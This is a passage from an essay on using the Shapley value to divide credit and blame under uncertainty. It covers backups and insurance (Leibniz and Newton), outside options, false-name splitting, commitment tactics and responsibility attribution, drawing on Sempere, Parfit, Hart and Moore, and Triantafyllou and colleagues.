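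Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that nobody should get more blame just because the evaluator doesn't fully know how people behave. A similar rule for credit would give each person the lowest share consistent with the evidence. If p is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, Leibniz gets 10 and Newton gets 70. The remaining 20 goes to nobody, so the rule isn't efficient, but it avoids giving either man too much credit.

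When the agent is software, the evaluator can sometimes rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete an event from a language model agent's run, rerun everything from that point and compare the results. Sempere noted that to calculate forecasters' Shapley values, we would need to know what each would have predicted after seeing only some of the other forecasts. We can test this with bots by making them forget the other forecasts, which we can't do with people.

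If Leibniz were a program, an evaluator could restore a copy saved before Newton's success and run it a hundred times without Newton. If it invented calculus in 30 of those runs, the estimate of p would be 0.3 and Leibniz's share would be 15. A copy saved after the training would succeed every time, which would raise his share to 50.

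## Self-modifying when future need is uncertain

Training after Newton's success earned Leibniz nothing because nobody would ever need his new ability. The forum commenter allowed an exception for cases where somebody might need it later. Suppose the only record of calculus is a manuscript on Newton's desk, and a fire may destroy it before anyone makes a copy. If it burned, Leibniz could work calculus out again only if he had trained.

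Let q be the chance that Newton's work fails or disappears and a prepared Leibniz restores it. As before, p is the chance that Leibniz would have become able to invent calculus without Newton. If he is prepared, the expected worths are:

- v(nobody) = 0
- v(Newton) = 100(1 − q)
- v(Leibniz) = 100p
- v(Newton and Leibniz) = 100

Leibniz adds 100p if he enters the room first. If he enters after Newton, he raises the expected worth from 100(1 − q) to 100, so he adds 100q. His share is the average of the two:

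φ(Leibniz) = ½ × 100p + ½ × 100q = 50(p + q)

Newton gets the remaining 100 − 50(p + q). When q is zero, Leibniz gets 50p, as in the case where calculus was safe.

The formula also holds if Leibniz can't repair every loss. If there is a 10% chance of fire and a trained Leibniz would restore calculus half the time, q is 0.05. The two men's expected total drops to 95, but Leibniz still adds 5 to what Newton would achieve alone.

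### Credit before and after the fire

From here on, q is 0.05. One version of Leibniz, the follower, trains only because he sees Newton succeed, so his p is 0. Another, the self-starter, trains whether or not Newton exists, so his p is 1. The formula gives the follower 2.5 and the self-starter 52.5.

An evaluator could instead wait to see whether there is a fire and then divide the credit for what happened. If the manuscript survives, Newton alone is worth 100. If it burns, Newton alone is worth 0, and calculus exists only because Leibniz restores it.

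| | Follower / Newton | Self-starter / Newton |
|---|---|---|
| No fire (95%) | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| Fire (5%) | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Average | 2.5 / 97.5 | 52.5 / 47.5 |

If a fire destroys Newton's manuscript, he still shares the credit with the follower, because the follower would never have trained without it. The self-starter doesn't share the credit with Newton and receives the full 100.

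The averages always match the formula. *Improving KernelSHAP*, a paper on calculating Shapley values, describes a game with random worths as one that becomes an ordinary game once the uncertainty is settled. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) points out that the average of the Shapley values in those ordinary games equals the Shapley value of the game with average worths. This follows from linearity, since the formula's weights are fixed and averaging before or after applying them gives the same result.

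So a follower who gets nothing when there is no fire has no complaint if he would have received the full 50 after one. But the evaluator has to choose one method and keep to it. An evaluator who gives the follower 2.5 when there is no fire and 50 when there is one gives him 4.875 on average, almost twice his share. The two methods also differ in risk, and a person who dislikes gambling may prefer a certain 2.5 to a 5% chance of 50.

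### When preparation costs something

Whichever version of Leibniz trains, he adds 5 to expected output, because he saves calculus in 5% of cases. Training therefore benefits the two men together only if it costs less than 5. The table assumes that Leibniz bears the cost himself and would get nothing if he didn't train.

| Cost of training | Net gain to both men together | Follower's net gain | Self-starter's net gain |
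|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 48.5 |
| 30 | −25 | −27.5 | 22.5 |
| 60 | −55 | −57.5 | −7.5 |

The follower trains only if it costs less than 2.5, so he turns down useful training that costs between 2.5 and 5. The self-starter trains at any cost below 52.5. At a cost of 30, he gains 22.5 and Newton loses 47.5, so together they are 25 worse off. This is the same waste as in the queue for a job, except that the spare has a small real use here.

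If the evaluator can observe the cost of training, it can correct the follower's incentive by subtracting that cost from the worth of every coalition in which he would have trained. He trains only when Newton is there, so only the worth of the whole group falls, and the two men split the cost equally. At a cost of 4, each gains 0.5 from the training, so the follower trains. With this correction, he makes the right choice whatever the cost.

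The same repair doesn't help the self-starter. He would have paid for his training with or without Newton, so the cost reduces what he adds in both orders of entry, and he bears all of it. His net gain is still 52.5 minus the cost.

### Insurance or gaming

Most people would fall somewhere between these two extremes. Suppose Leibniz's training raises p by d and also enables him to restore calculus after a fire. His share rises by 50(d + q), and expected output rises by 100q. Newton's share therefore changes by 50(q − d).

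By definition, the training is gaming exactly when Newton loses, which happens when d is greater than q. Suppose the training raises output by 5 units. If it would raise Leibniz's chance of inventing calculus without Newton by 3 percentage points, Leibniz's share rises by 4 and Newton's rises by 1. If it would raise that chance by 20 points, Leibniz's share rises by 12.5 and Newton's falls by 7.5.

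The forum's caveat therefore covers two cases. In the first, Leibniz prepares only for the chance that Newton's existing work will fail, which is honest insurance, and he gets half of its value. In the second, he also makes himable to replace a Newton who never existed, and his credit for that can be far more than the insurance is worth. The Shapley value weights the two orders of entry equally, so Leibniz gets credit for his readiness as though there were an even chance of a world without Newton.

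The Shapley value exaggerates Leibniz's contribution less if he decides to train early, while Newton may still fail. Let q be the chance that Newton fails. If q is 0.5, Leibniz adds 50 to expected output by training and gets 75. If q is 0.9, he adds 90 and gets 95. The excess is 50(1 − q), which disappears only if Newton is certain to fail.

### Investing before the bargaining starts

Economists have studied both errors in business, where people often have to invest before they know how they will divide the proceeds. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, used the Shapley value to study who should own the assets that people work with. In their model, each person chooses at date 0 how much to spend improving their own skills. At date 1 they produce, trade, and split the gains according to their Shapley values. They can't fix the shares in advance because the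 investments and later trades are too complicated to describe in a contract.

In one of their examples, a chef can pay 100 to learn a cuisine that is useful only on one particular yacht and only to a tycoon, who values it at 240. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, because there are plenty of others. He then expects half of 240, or 120, so he learns it.

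More generally, a person's private return on a little extra investment is a weighted average of what that investment adds to each coalition they belong to. Hart and Moore assume that it adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one, so the average can't exceed what it adds to the whole group. Under this and some further assumptions, they prove that nobody invests more than the efficient amount, and people generally invest less, whoever owns the assets.

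The follower satisfies this assumption if we count what he would have done without Newton, because his training adds 0 without Newton and 5 with him. The self-starter violates it, because his training adds 100 alone and only 5 with Newton. Hart and Moore recognise that people may overinvest when the assumption fails. The usual worry is a holdup, in which partners take part of the return on an investment someone else has already made. With overinvestment, they write, "holdups may be good, not bad!" They find it hard to say whether overinvestment or underinvestment matters more in practice.

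An important difference from dividing credit is that Hart and Moore's people bargain after they have invested, so what a coalition can achieve depends on the skills its members now have. Under that "can do now" reading, a follower who has finished training is worth 100 without Newton, so he gets the self-starter's 52.5. He too would then train when training was wasteful. The chef can't profit this way, because his cuisine is useless without the yacht and the tycoon, however he came to learn it.

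People may also learn the wrong kind of skill. Hart and Moore show that even if learning is free, a person may choose a skill partly for its usefulness in a smaller group. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of fire. Leibniz could copy Newton's manuscript, which would always restore calculus but would be no use without Newton. Or he could train regardless, which would restore it only half the time. Copying would add 10 to expected output and get him 5, while training would add 5 and get him 52.5, so he trains instead of copying.

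### Players who may fail

*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) models backups by giving each player a fixed chance of surviving and defining a coalition's worth as the chance that its surviving members succeed. Its main example is a communication network whose links may break. If Newton survives with probability 0.95, Leibniz always survives and success is worth 100, Leibniz's Shapley value is 52.5.

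Because the model gives a player the same chance of surviving in every coalition, it can describe the self-starter but not the follower, who is ready only if Newton has succeeded. Anyone who uses it to reward backups therefore assumes that the backups would have been ready whether or not Newton succeeded.

*Cooperative Max Games and Agent Failures* (Bachrach, Savani and Shah, 2014) applies the idea to a firm that hires several research teams and uses the best technology they produce. If the firm paid only the winning team, teams working on risky but promising technologies might not make an effort. So the paper proposes setting each team's pay in advance, according to its ability and its chance of failing. The value of a coalition is the expected quality of the best result among its teams that don't fail.

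They prove that such games are submodular, so a team's Shapley value is at least as large as the amount it adds to the others' expected result. Suppose two teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, and a success is worth 100. Together they have a 75% chance of at least one success, so each gets 37.5, but each adds only 25 to what the other would achieve alone. If running a team costs 30, the second team makes a profit of 7.5 by joining, while the first loses 12.5. The second team does insure against the first one failing, but running it costs 5 more than it adds.

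In the same example, one team would gain by making the other less reliable. If the first team cuts the second's chance of success from 50% to 10%, the expected total falls from 75 to 55, but the first team's share rises from 37.5 to 47.5. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, in these games, no team loses by making another less reliable. If all the teams have the same chance of failing, and that chance can only change for all of them at once, no team gains by raising it.

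This incentive depends on the teams being able to replace each other. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu, 2019) compares two games about credit for scientific papers. In the first, a coalition gets a paper's value if it includes any one of its authors, and in the second it needs all of them. An author's Shapley value is the same in both games if nobody can fail. If authors can fail, making the co-authors more reliable lowers that value in the first game, while making them less reliable lowers it in the second. Leibniz is in the first situation, so a higher q raises his share.

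### Telling the follower from the self-starter

The follower and the self-starter would both pass a test of their abilities. Once trained, they also act alike whatever happens, restoring calculus if there is a fire and doing nothing otherwise. They differ only in what they would have done without Newton, and that difference is worth 50.

When Leibniz started training is some evidence of why he trained, but it can mislead. Someone may prepare years in advance solely to be Newton's backup, and someone who started after Newton's success might have taken up the subject anyway.

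The evaluator could give everyone the average. If half of all trained Leibnizes are self-starters, each would get 27.5. But followers would then have a reason to train whenever it costs less than 27.5, though they add only 5. If training costs 20 and the evaluator keeps the average up to date, new followers profit until only 35% of those who have trained are self-starters.

Even establishing that someone is ready can be difficult when people know their own abilities better than others do. *Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a project with a deadline, in which each worker privately knows how likely they are to finish a task on time. One example has two tasks, with a strong and a weak worker available for each. To keep the numbers whole, suppose finishing on time is worth 192. If everyone is honest, the expected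 value is 108, and the Shapley shares are 47 for each strong worker and 7 for each weak one. A strong worker who claims to be certain of finishing on time gets 67.

Zhao and colleagues remove this gain by basing the pay of those who do the work on how long they actually take. They prove that these workers then do best by telling the truth. The weak workers can still exaggerate, because they are idle and have no performance to check. The remedy is to pay each idle worker as though they were as good as the person doing the task. Idle workers then gain nothing by lying, but each gets 21 instead of 7, and the total payout is 136 for a project with an expected value of 108.

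The same remedy would work worse in Leibniz's case. If the evaluator gave every trained Leibniz 52.5, a follower would have no reason to pose as a self-starter. But Newton's true share beside a follower is 97.5, so the two payments would add up to 150 for an invention worth 100. Followers would also train at any cost below 52.5.

Counterfactual value avoids the problem for Leibniz but moves it to Newton. Leibniz gets 5 whichever version he is, so the evaluator needs to know only q, and he trains exactly when training costs less than 5. Newton gets 100 if Leibniz is a follower and 0 if he is a self-starter, so their values add up to 105 in the first case and 5 in the second.

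### Rescue by luck

A different commenter under Sempere's first post also objected to the Shapley value because of uncertainty, arguing that ignoring the order in which people act makes sense only if everyone knows perfectly what the others will do. Suppose someone spends a lot of money on a project that will almost certainly be useless, and another party happens to save it. The Shapley value can give the first party half the credit for a terrible decision.

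Sempere accepts that the Shapley value doesn't account for people's intentions or what they could reasonably have expected. He suggests averaging the Shapley values across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the project costs 40 and there is a 1% chance that the rescuer appears. The project yields 100 if the rescuer appears and nothing otherwise. If the rescuer appears, each party gets 50, but beforehand the first party could expect only 1% of 50, or 0.5, in return for spending 40.

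This answers the complaint about rewarding bad decisions, but not the one about dividing the credit. The commenter thought the rescuer should be able to claim the full amount, but the rescuer's expected share before the outcome is known is also 0.5, because averaging treats the two parties as equally as the original formula does.

The evaluator can distinguish the two parties by using what each knew when deciding. The rescuer could see the half-finished project and expected 50, while the first party expected 0.5. These figures help in judging the two decisions, but they add up to 50.5, not the 100 the parties achieved or the 1 they could have expected at the start. Expected Shapley values add up to the expected total only if the evaluator uses the same probabilities for everyone.

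Sempere does not settle whether to use the agent's information or the evaluator's. An evaluator who uses the agent's information can praise well-meant but misguided acts, and condemn people who tried to do harm but were too incompetent to succeed. An evaluator who uses their own information can reward a skilled but unlucky entrepreneur. He warns that rewarding anything other than outcomes risks encouraging incompetence.

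The choice of probability estimate matters for insurance too. If the follower believes that the risk of losing Newton's work is 20% when it is really 5%, an evaluator who uses his estimate will give him 10 for training that adds only 5, so he gains by overestimating the danger. Sempere suggests asking what a reasonable agent ought to have known. That would limit his gain, but someone would still have to decide how likely a reasonable agent would have thought a fire was.

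## Making oneself necessary

Leibniz's training let him step in if Newton's work failed. A player can also gain credit by becoming harder to do without, for instance by having something better to do elsewhere or by arranging things so that the others can't manage alone.

### An option that nobody uses

In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, four people can save a hundred others if all four take part. Nobody else can help, and if any of the four stays away, all hundred will die. One of the four, again called Dan, could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people on his own.

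All four together are worth 100 lives. Any smaller group that includes Dan is worth 50, and any group without him is worth 0. So Dan adds 50 if he enters the room first, second or third, and 100 if he enters last, for an average of 62.5. Each of the others adds 50 if they enter last and nothing otherwise, for an average of 12.5.

| | Dan has no other option | Dan could save 50 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
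| Dan's Shapley value | 25 | 62.5 |
| Each other rescuer's Shapley value | 25 | 12.5 |
| Dan's counterfactual value | 100 | 100 |
| Each other rescuer's counterfactual value | 100 | 50 |

Dan joins the mission in both columns, and the same hundred people live. Having an option he never uses still moves 37.5 lives' worth of credit to him from the other three.

Sempere notices this effect and counts it in the Shapley value's favour, because it leads Dan to the right choice. If he leaves, the total is 50 and he gets all of it. If he stays, he gets 62.5. As the magazine Philosophy Now explains, dividing the total equally would give him 25 for staying and 50 for leaving, so he would leave the hundred to die. A Shapley calculation that ignored the fifty whenever Dan stayed would create the same problem, because he would have a reason to take the other option if he got no credit for giving it up.

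A person can game the Shapley value by acquiring an outside option just for the credit. If n people are all indispensable to a project, and one of them could achieve x elsewhere, that option raises the person's share of the credit by x(n − 1)/n, even if it stays unused. With ten people, the increase is 90% of x. If Dan cared only about credit, he would sacrifice up to 37.5 lives' worth of other good to acquire an option he never meant to use. The option would not raise his counterfactual value, because the mission fails without him either way.

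Outside options also matter when donors coordinate. In 2014 a donor told GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should get $6 million, while the donor preferred $8 million. They had to decide how much GiveWell should cut its own recommendation in response.

Sempere proposes that the two players divide the gains from cooperating equally. For two players, this is the Shapley value: each gets what they could achieve alone plus half of the surplus. In a simplified version, a donor has $1 million and little information. By the donor's own standards, the money is worth 2 units at SCI, 1 unit at GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and 0.2 units at the charity the donor would choose without advice. Advice that sends the money to SCI therefore creates a surplus of 1.8.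 The donor gets 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the adviser gets 0.9.

Suppose the donor had already found out about GiveDirectly. The money would still go to SCI, but the surplus would be only 1, so the donor would get 1.5 and the adviser 0.5. By the definition of gaming, a donor who looks up GiveDirectly before asking for advice has gamed the division. Still, the adviser has contributed less, because the donor needed the advice less. Sempere points out that treating the donor's outside option as worthless would be harsh on a donor who had a good one. But nobody can observe what the donor would have done if GiveWell had never existed.

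### The caller who does no work

Sempere describes a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter Parasite hears about it and phones Anna Altruist, who supplies all the money and work. In another version, Pamela Philanthropist phones Anna and they each supply half.

Suppose the project is worth 100, Anna would not have heard of it without the call, and neither caller would have done it alone. In both versions, the caller and Anna together produce 100 and each alone produces 0. Peter therefore gets 50, the same as Pamela. Sempere would like a rule that gives Pamela more.

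Part of the problem disappears if the worths include costs. Suppose the project takes money and time worth 60, which leaves a net worth of 40. Each person then gets 20 after costs. When Peter phones, Anna puts in the whole 60, so her credit before costs is 80 and his is 20. When Pamela phones, she and Anna each put in 30, so each has a credit of 50 before costs.

Sempere also suggests treating every moment of a person's consciousness as a separate player and then adding up each person's shares. If Peter's call takes six minutes, he contributes one six-minute block and Anna contributes a thousand. All the blocks are necessary, so Peter gets only about 0.1. But this approach favours slow workers. If Pamela needed 100 hours for her half of the work and Anna needed 50, Pamela would get two thirds of the credit.

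Neither repair deals with a caller who creates the need for the call. Ignoring costs again, suppose Anna had a chance h of finding the project by herself. Then v(Anna) is 100h, and Peter gets 50(1 − h). If the project is on a noticeboard that Anna reads every morning, h is 1 and Peter gets nothing. But if he takes the notice down one night and phones her the next day, Anna alone seems to be worth 0 and Peter seems to deserve 50, although the project is as valuable as before.

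Whether this works depends on when the evaluator removes Peter. If the evaluator removes him the next morning, the notice is already gone and Anna does nothing, so Peter gets 50. If the evaluator removes him before he takes the notice down, Anna reads it and does the project without him, so he gets 0. The timing also matters for an employee who makes himself indispensable by never letting colleagues learn his job. The work would stop if he disappeared today, but if he had never joined, somebody else would have learned to do it.

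Counterfactual value has the same weakness, and the effect is larger. If the evaluator removes Peter too late, his counterfactual value rises from 0 to 100.

People can also make themselves necessary by pushing others aside. A forum commenter worried that the Shapley value could reward someone for shoving paramedics out of the way to perform CPR, even if they injured the patient's spine. Suppose the patient's outcome is worth 100 if the paramedics perform CPR and 80 if a bystander does, and the bystander pushes the paramedics aside whenever both are present. He adds 80 if counted before the paramedics and −20 if counted after them, so his share is the average, 30.

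Pushing in beats standing back only if standing back earns him nothing. If he would have performed CPR had the paramedics been absent, he is still worth 80 alone. Standing back then gives him half of 80, or 40, as credit for being a substitute, so he would lose 10 by pushing in and has no reason to interfere.

### Causing the emergency

In a sillier example from the forum, a bus falls off a cliff, and Superman rescues it and carries the passengers to their destination early. The driver supposedly gets half the credit.

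Suppose an early arrival is worth 10 more than an ordinary journey, and a fatal crash is worth 1,000 less. An ordinary journey counts as 0, and somebody else would have driven safely if this driver had been absent. The driver's share depends on what he would have done without Superman:

| | Driver alone | Superman alone | Both | Driver's share | Superman's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver would have fallen anyway | −1,000 | 0 | 10 | −495 | 505 |
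| Driver goes over only because Superman is there | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Same, but Superman misses another rescue worth 30 | 0 | 30 | 10 | −10 | 20 |

Only the second driver gets half the credit, through a strange but effective shortcut. The careless driver gets a large negative share, even though his counterfactual value is 10 because Superman was there to catch the bus. As long as the worths include the crash that would have happened without Superman, the calculation doesn't need to leave any agents out here, although the people discussing the example concluded that it should.

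In a starker case from Sempere, X kills someone whose life is worth 100 and Y brings them back. X alone is worth −100, while Y alone and the two together are worth 0. X's Shapley value is the average of −100 and 0, or −50. Y's is the average of 0 and 100, or 50.

X's counterfactual value is 0, since Y would undo the harm, and Y's is 100. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that X and Y could conspire to do this a hundred times and ask for credit each time. They could then claim 10,000 units between them for having achieved nothing. Under the Shapley value, X would get −5,000 and Y 5,000. Because the shares always add up to the worth of the group, no side payment between the two can turn this into a profit.

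The Shapley value protects against the scheme only if somebody makes X pay. A committee that awards prizes but can't impose fines would give Y 50 per round and take nothing from X. The conspirators could divide the 50 between them.

The scheme also fails if X kills only because Y is standing by, since nobody would have died without Y. X alone is then worth 0, and both rules give both players 0. The pair can exploit counterfactual value only if X would kill regardless, or if the evaluator removes Y but still assumes that X would have committed the murder.

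Sempere adds that Y's credit rises to 100 if Y could have saved somebody else instead. X's share then falls to −100, because the killing leaves Y no time to save that other person, so a life is lost after all.

A murderer can even get credit because of someone else's crime. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a person into drinking a poison that will kill them painfully, and Y kills them painlessly before it takes effect. Suppose a painless death is worth −100 and a painful one −300. If Y acts only because of the poison, Y gets 100 and X gets −200. If Y would have killed the person anyway, Y adds −100 when entering first and 200 when entering after X, which averages to a share of 50. X's share is then −150. The two shares still sum to −100, so the pair can't gain by planning the death together, but a murderer who happens to find a poisoned victim gets a positive share.

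### Committing first

A player can also put pressure on others by making a choice that can't be undone. In Toby Ord's objection, Bob does this by paying for his half of the joint project before Alice has decided. Ord argued that comparing Shapley shares would then lead her to fund a separate project worth 10 instead of completing the joint project, worth 15.

A later commenter replied that a correct Shapley calculation already accounts for locked-in payments. Without Bob, Alice would fund the separate project, so she is worth 10 alone whichever project she now chooses, while Bob's payment achieves nothing without hers.

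| Alice's choice | Alice alone | Bob alone | Both | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the joint project | 10 | 0 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Fund the separate project | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Alice gets 2.5 more by completing the joint project. If we assume that Bob would have funded his own 10-unit project without her, she gets 7.5 if she completes the joint project and 5 if she doesn't, so the difference is again 2.5. The mistake was to compare the 7.5 from this calculation with the 10 she would get if Bob's money were still free to do good elsewhere.

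So Alice doesn't need Ord's remedy of leaving Bob out of the calculation. If she left him out, she would get all 15 units and he would get nothing, even though he paid half the cost.

This doesn't answer Sempere's worry, which is about Bob's decision to commit. If Alice and Bob had each funded a separate project, the total would have been 20. By paying first, Bob makes the joint project Alice's best option and reduces the total to 15. His payment works like a threat, because his $1,000 will go to waste unless she adds hers. Sempere says that giving in would leave Ord open to blackmail and encourage people to race to commit.

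Bob gets 2.5 or 7.5 in credit this way, depending on what he would have done without Alice, compared with 10 for a separate project. But he gains control over her money, so the tactic appeals to someone who wants the joint project to succeed for its own sake.

Alice could deter him with a known policy of never completing a project that someone has forced on her. If the policy works, the total is 20. If Bob commits anyway, she funds her separate project and the total is 10. Giving in always produces 15. The policy is therefore better on average if it is more than 50% likely to deter him.

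Ord is right when Alice has no chance of deterring Bob. In Ord's second example, Bob hasn't paid yet but is certain to pay for family reasons. No policy of Alice's could deter him, so she should complete the project. In Ord's terms, Bob's decision isn't "live". Other commenters argued that many decisions by large charitable funders are live even after the money is spent, because the same organisations will meet again and adjust to each other's habits.

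Sempere traces the disagreement to decision theory. Under causal decision theory, Alice should choose the act with the best effects from now on, and Bob's payment is already in the past. Sempere prefers theories under which she should follow the policy that would have been best before Bob decided, since he may have predicted how she would react. He suggests that both sides can still use the Shapley value, but with different sets of players. Causal decision theorists would include only the agents they can still affect, while people who follow the other theories might also include some who have already acted.

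Committing first isn't always an advantage. In GiveWell's case, if the donor revealed the plan to give $1 million, GiveWell would recommend less money for SCI, which would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would get $7 million. Bob gains by announcing his gift because Alice adds to it, whereas GiveWell would respond to the donor's announcement by moving money elsewhere.

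A player can sometimes gain by committing to do nothing. Suppose Alice or Bob could do a job worth 100 at a personal cost of 30. If the worths ignore this cost, each gets 50 no matter who does the job. Bob would like to be the first to announce that he won't do it while Alice is available. He still gets 50, because he could do the job if she were absent, and she does the work for a net gain of 20. But if both make this promise, the job doesn't get done and both get 0. Subtracting the cost from the worths removes the reason to commit first, because each then gets 35 after costs, whoever does the work.

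### More blame for doing better

A player may also become the only person who can fix the problem. When evaluators divide blame, this can count against someone who has just improved the outcome, as happened to Ann when she switched to a small job because Ben was idle.

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a property, performance monotonicity, that would prevent this. It requires that if one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, and the group's expected total doesn't fall, that agent's blame doesn't rise.

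They prove that no rule can satisfy this condition and also be efficient, symmetric and blameless towards null players. Their proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2:

- If both choose 0, they produce 0.
- If one chooses 0 and the other 2, or both choose 2, they produce 2.
- Any other pair of choices produces 0.9.

As with Ann and Ben, a coalition's worth is the improvement its members could have made if nobody else had changed. At first both agents choose 0. Either agent alone could have raised the total to 2, and both together could not have raised it further. The two are interchangeable, so they split the blame for the missing 2 units equally, 1 each.

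Now the first agent switches to 1, and the total rises to 0.9. The second agent can no longer raise the total alone, because it would stay at 0.9 whatever that agent chose. The second agent also adds nothing to what the first could do, so it is a null player and gets no blame. The first agent could still raise the total to 2 by choosing 2, so it gets all the blame for the missing 1.1 units. Its switch to 1 improved the total but increased its blame from 1 to 1.1.

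At each step, efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition allow only this division of the blame. Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the first agent's marginal contributions have changed. That agent used to add nothing once the second agent had fixed the problem, and now it adds 1.1. An agent that starts at 1 can also do the reverse and switch to 0. This cuts its own blame by 0.1, but the group loses 0.9 and the second agent's blame rises from 0 to 1.

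The effect also appeared in a simulation in which two agents steered one figure across a grid. The first agent chose the moves, and the second could override them for a small penalty. The second agent planned using a model of how the first behaved. It performed best when this model was accurate, but it could have received less Shapley blame by acting on a false one.

One way to restore performance monotonicity is to blame each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. This rule measures what an agent adds to the empty coalition rather than to everyone else, so it equals the counterfactual value of the blame game only when there are no other agents. It can assign too much blame. When both agents choose 0, for example, it assigns each of them blame for the full 2 units. It can also assign too little, because it assigns none when an improvement requires two agents to change at once.

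Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each non-empty group of agents, it takes the amount by which the group could have improved the total and divides that amount equally among the group's pivotal members (those who aren't null players). An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of non-empty groups.

The table gives the first agent's blame, then the second's. In the last row, the middle outcome is worth 0.4 instead of 0.9.

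| Choices | Total | Shapley value | Improvement possible alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| First chooses 1, second 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 / 0 | 1.1 / 0 | 0.73 / 0 |
| Same, with a smaller improvement | 0.4 | 1.6 / 0 | 1.6 / 0 | 1.07 / 0 |

Average participation corrects the original example but not the modified one, where the first agent's blame still rises from 1 to 1.07. The rule guarantees performance monotonicity only if the same agents remain pivotal after the policy change, and here the second agent stops being pivotal.

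Ann and Ben are both pivotal before and after her switch, so the guarantee applies to them. Under average participation, Ann's blame falls from 2 to 1.5 when she takes the small job, instead of rising from 0.5 to 4.5. But this rule leaves much of the blame unassigned. After her switch they are 9 units short of what they could have produced, and the rule assigns them only 1.5 each. In experiments with four agents, it assigned less blame the more agents had to act together to improve the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that too little blame can itself encourage bad behaviour.

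Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic later studied responsibility for particular events rather than average performance. Their 2022 paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes an assassin who has two chances to poison someone's water. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Under a well-known rule by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, the assassin's responsibility is 1 if the assassin had no plan to use the second chance. But if the assassin would have tried again after holding back the first time, it is only 1/2, because preventing the death would have required changing two actions instead of one.

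So an assassin could halve their responsibility by becoming more determined to kill. The 2022 paper removes this advantage by leaving an agent's own backup actions out of the number of changes required, so responsibility is 1 in both cases. The Shapley value already assigns full blame in both cases if the player is the whole person, because removing the assassin removes both attempts.

The paper also considers a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died. The paper's definition of a cause takes this response into account, so the bodyguard doesn't count as a cause of the death. If we instead imagined the antidote in the wine but left the poison there too, the victim would survive, and the bodyguard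 would seem partly responsible for the death.

Finding an event's causes this way means searching through the actions that each agent could have taken instead. The 2022 paper checked them exhaustively, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents and decisions grows. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) searches more efficiently by using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences of actions.

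## Entering under several names

The shares so far all depend on a fixed list of players. A person who gets onto the list twice holds two places in the line and can collect a share for each. The work doesn't change, so v(N) stays the same and any gain comes out of the other players' shares.

Alice and Bob's joint project needs $1,000 from each of them, and each gets 7.5 of its 15 units. Suppose Alice sends her money as two donations of $500 from different accounts. The project now seems to have three donors, none of whom can achieve anything without the other two, so each account gets 5 units, which gives Alice 10 in total and leaves Bob with 5.

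Sempere poses a puzzle with the same structure. The Puppies Liberation Front pulls 30 drowning puppies out of a pond and the Front for the Liberation of Puppies dries them, so each gets credit for 15. The second group then spins off a third, the Front for Puppie Liberation, to look after the towels. Each of the three now gets credit for 10, so the two groups that used to be one get 20 in total instead of 15.

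Suppose a project needs all of its n players, and one of them splits into k names, each holding a part the project needs. The value is divided equally among the n + k − 1 names, so the splitter's fraction rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson point out that splitting multiplies the fraction by nk/(n + k − 1). With two players, two names raise the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten names raise it to 10/11.

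Bob can do the same. Aziz and Paterson (2009) note in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* that everyone in such a game has the same reason to split, which would return them to parity, though they may waste resources on the way. Burnat and Davidson show that going from k names to k + 1 raises the splitter's fraction by (n − 1)/((n + k − 1)(n + k)), so even a small cost per name eventually makes another one unprofitable. If each extra account costs 1 unit, Alice gains 2.5 from a second name and 1.25 from a third, but a fourth would add only 0.75, so she stops at three. If Bob also adds names, they both continue until they have four each. Each then gets 7.5 again, minus the 3 spent on extra accounts.

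Charging more than a sixth of the project's value for each extra name would stop this kind of splitting, regardless of the number of players. For Alice and Bob, the fee would have to exceed 2.5 units, which is high for opening an account.

### Parts and copies

Unlike Alice, an applicant who uses two names could do the whole job under either one. Suppose an applicant in the hiring game has m rivals and enters under k names. The employer appears to have m + k applicants, each with a share of 100/((m + k)(m + k + 1)), so the applicant earns 100k/((m + k)(m + k + 1)) in total.

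| Rivals | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 6 names | 12 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33.33 | 25 | 14.29 | 7.69 |
| 1 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 15 | 10.71 | 6.59 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 2.78 | 3.33 | 3.85 | 3.51 |

A sole applicant who enters under a second name loses a third of their share, but one of seven applicants can more than double theirs by using six names. Adding a name helps only if the applicant is using fewer names than they have rivals.

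Even then, the employer gains most. When one of the seven applicants uses six names, the employer gains 4.81 and that applicant gains 2.06, while the six honest applicants lose a total of 6.87.

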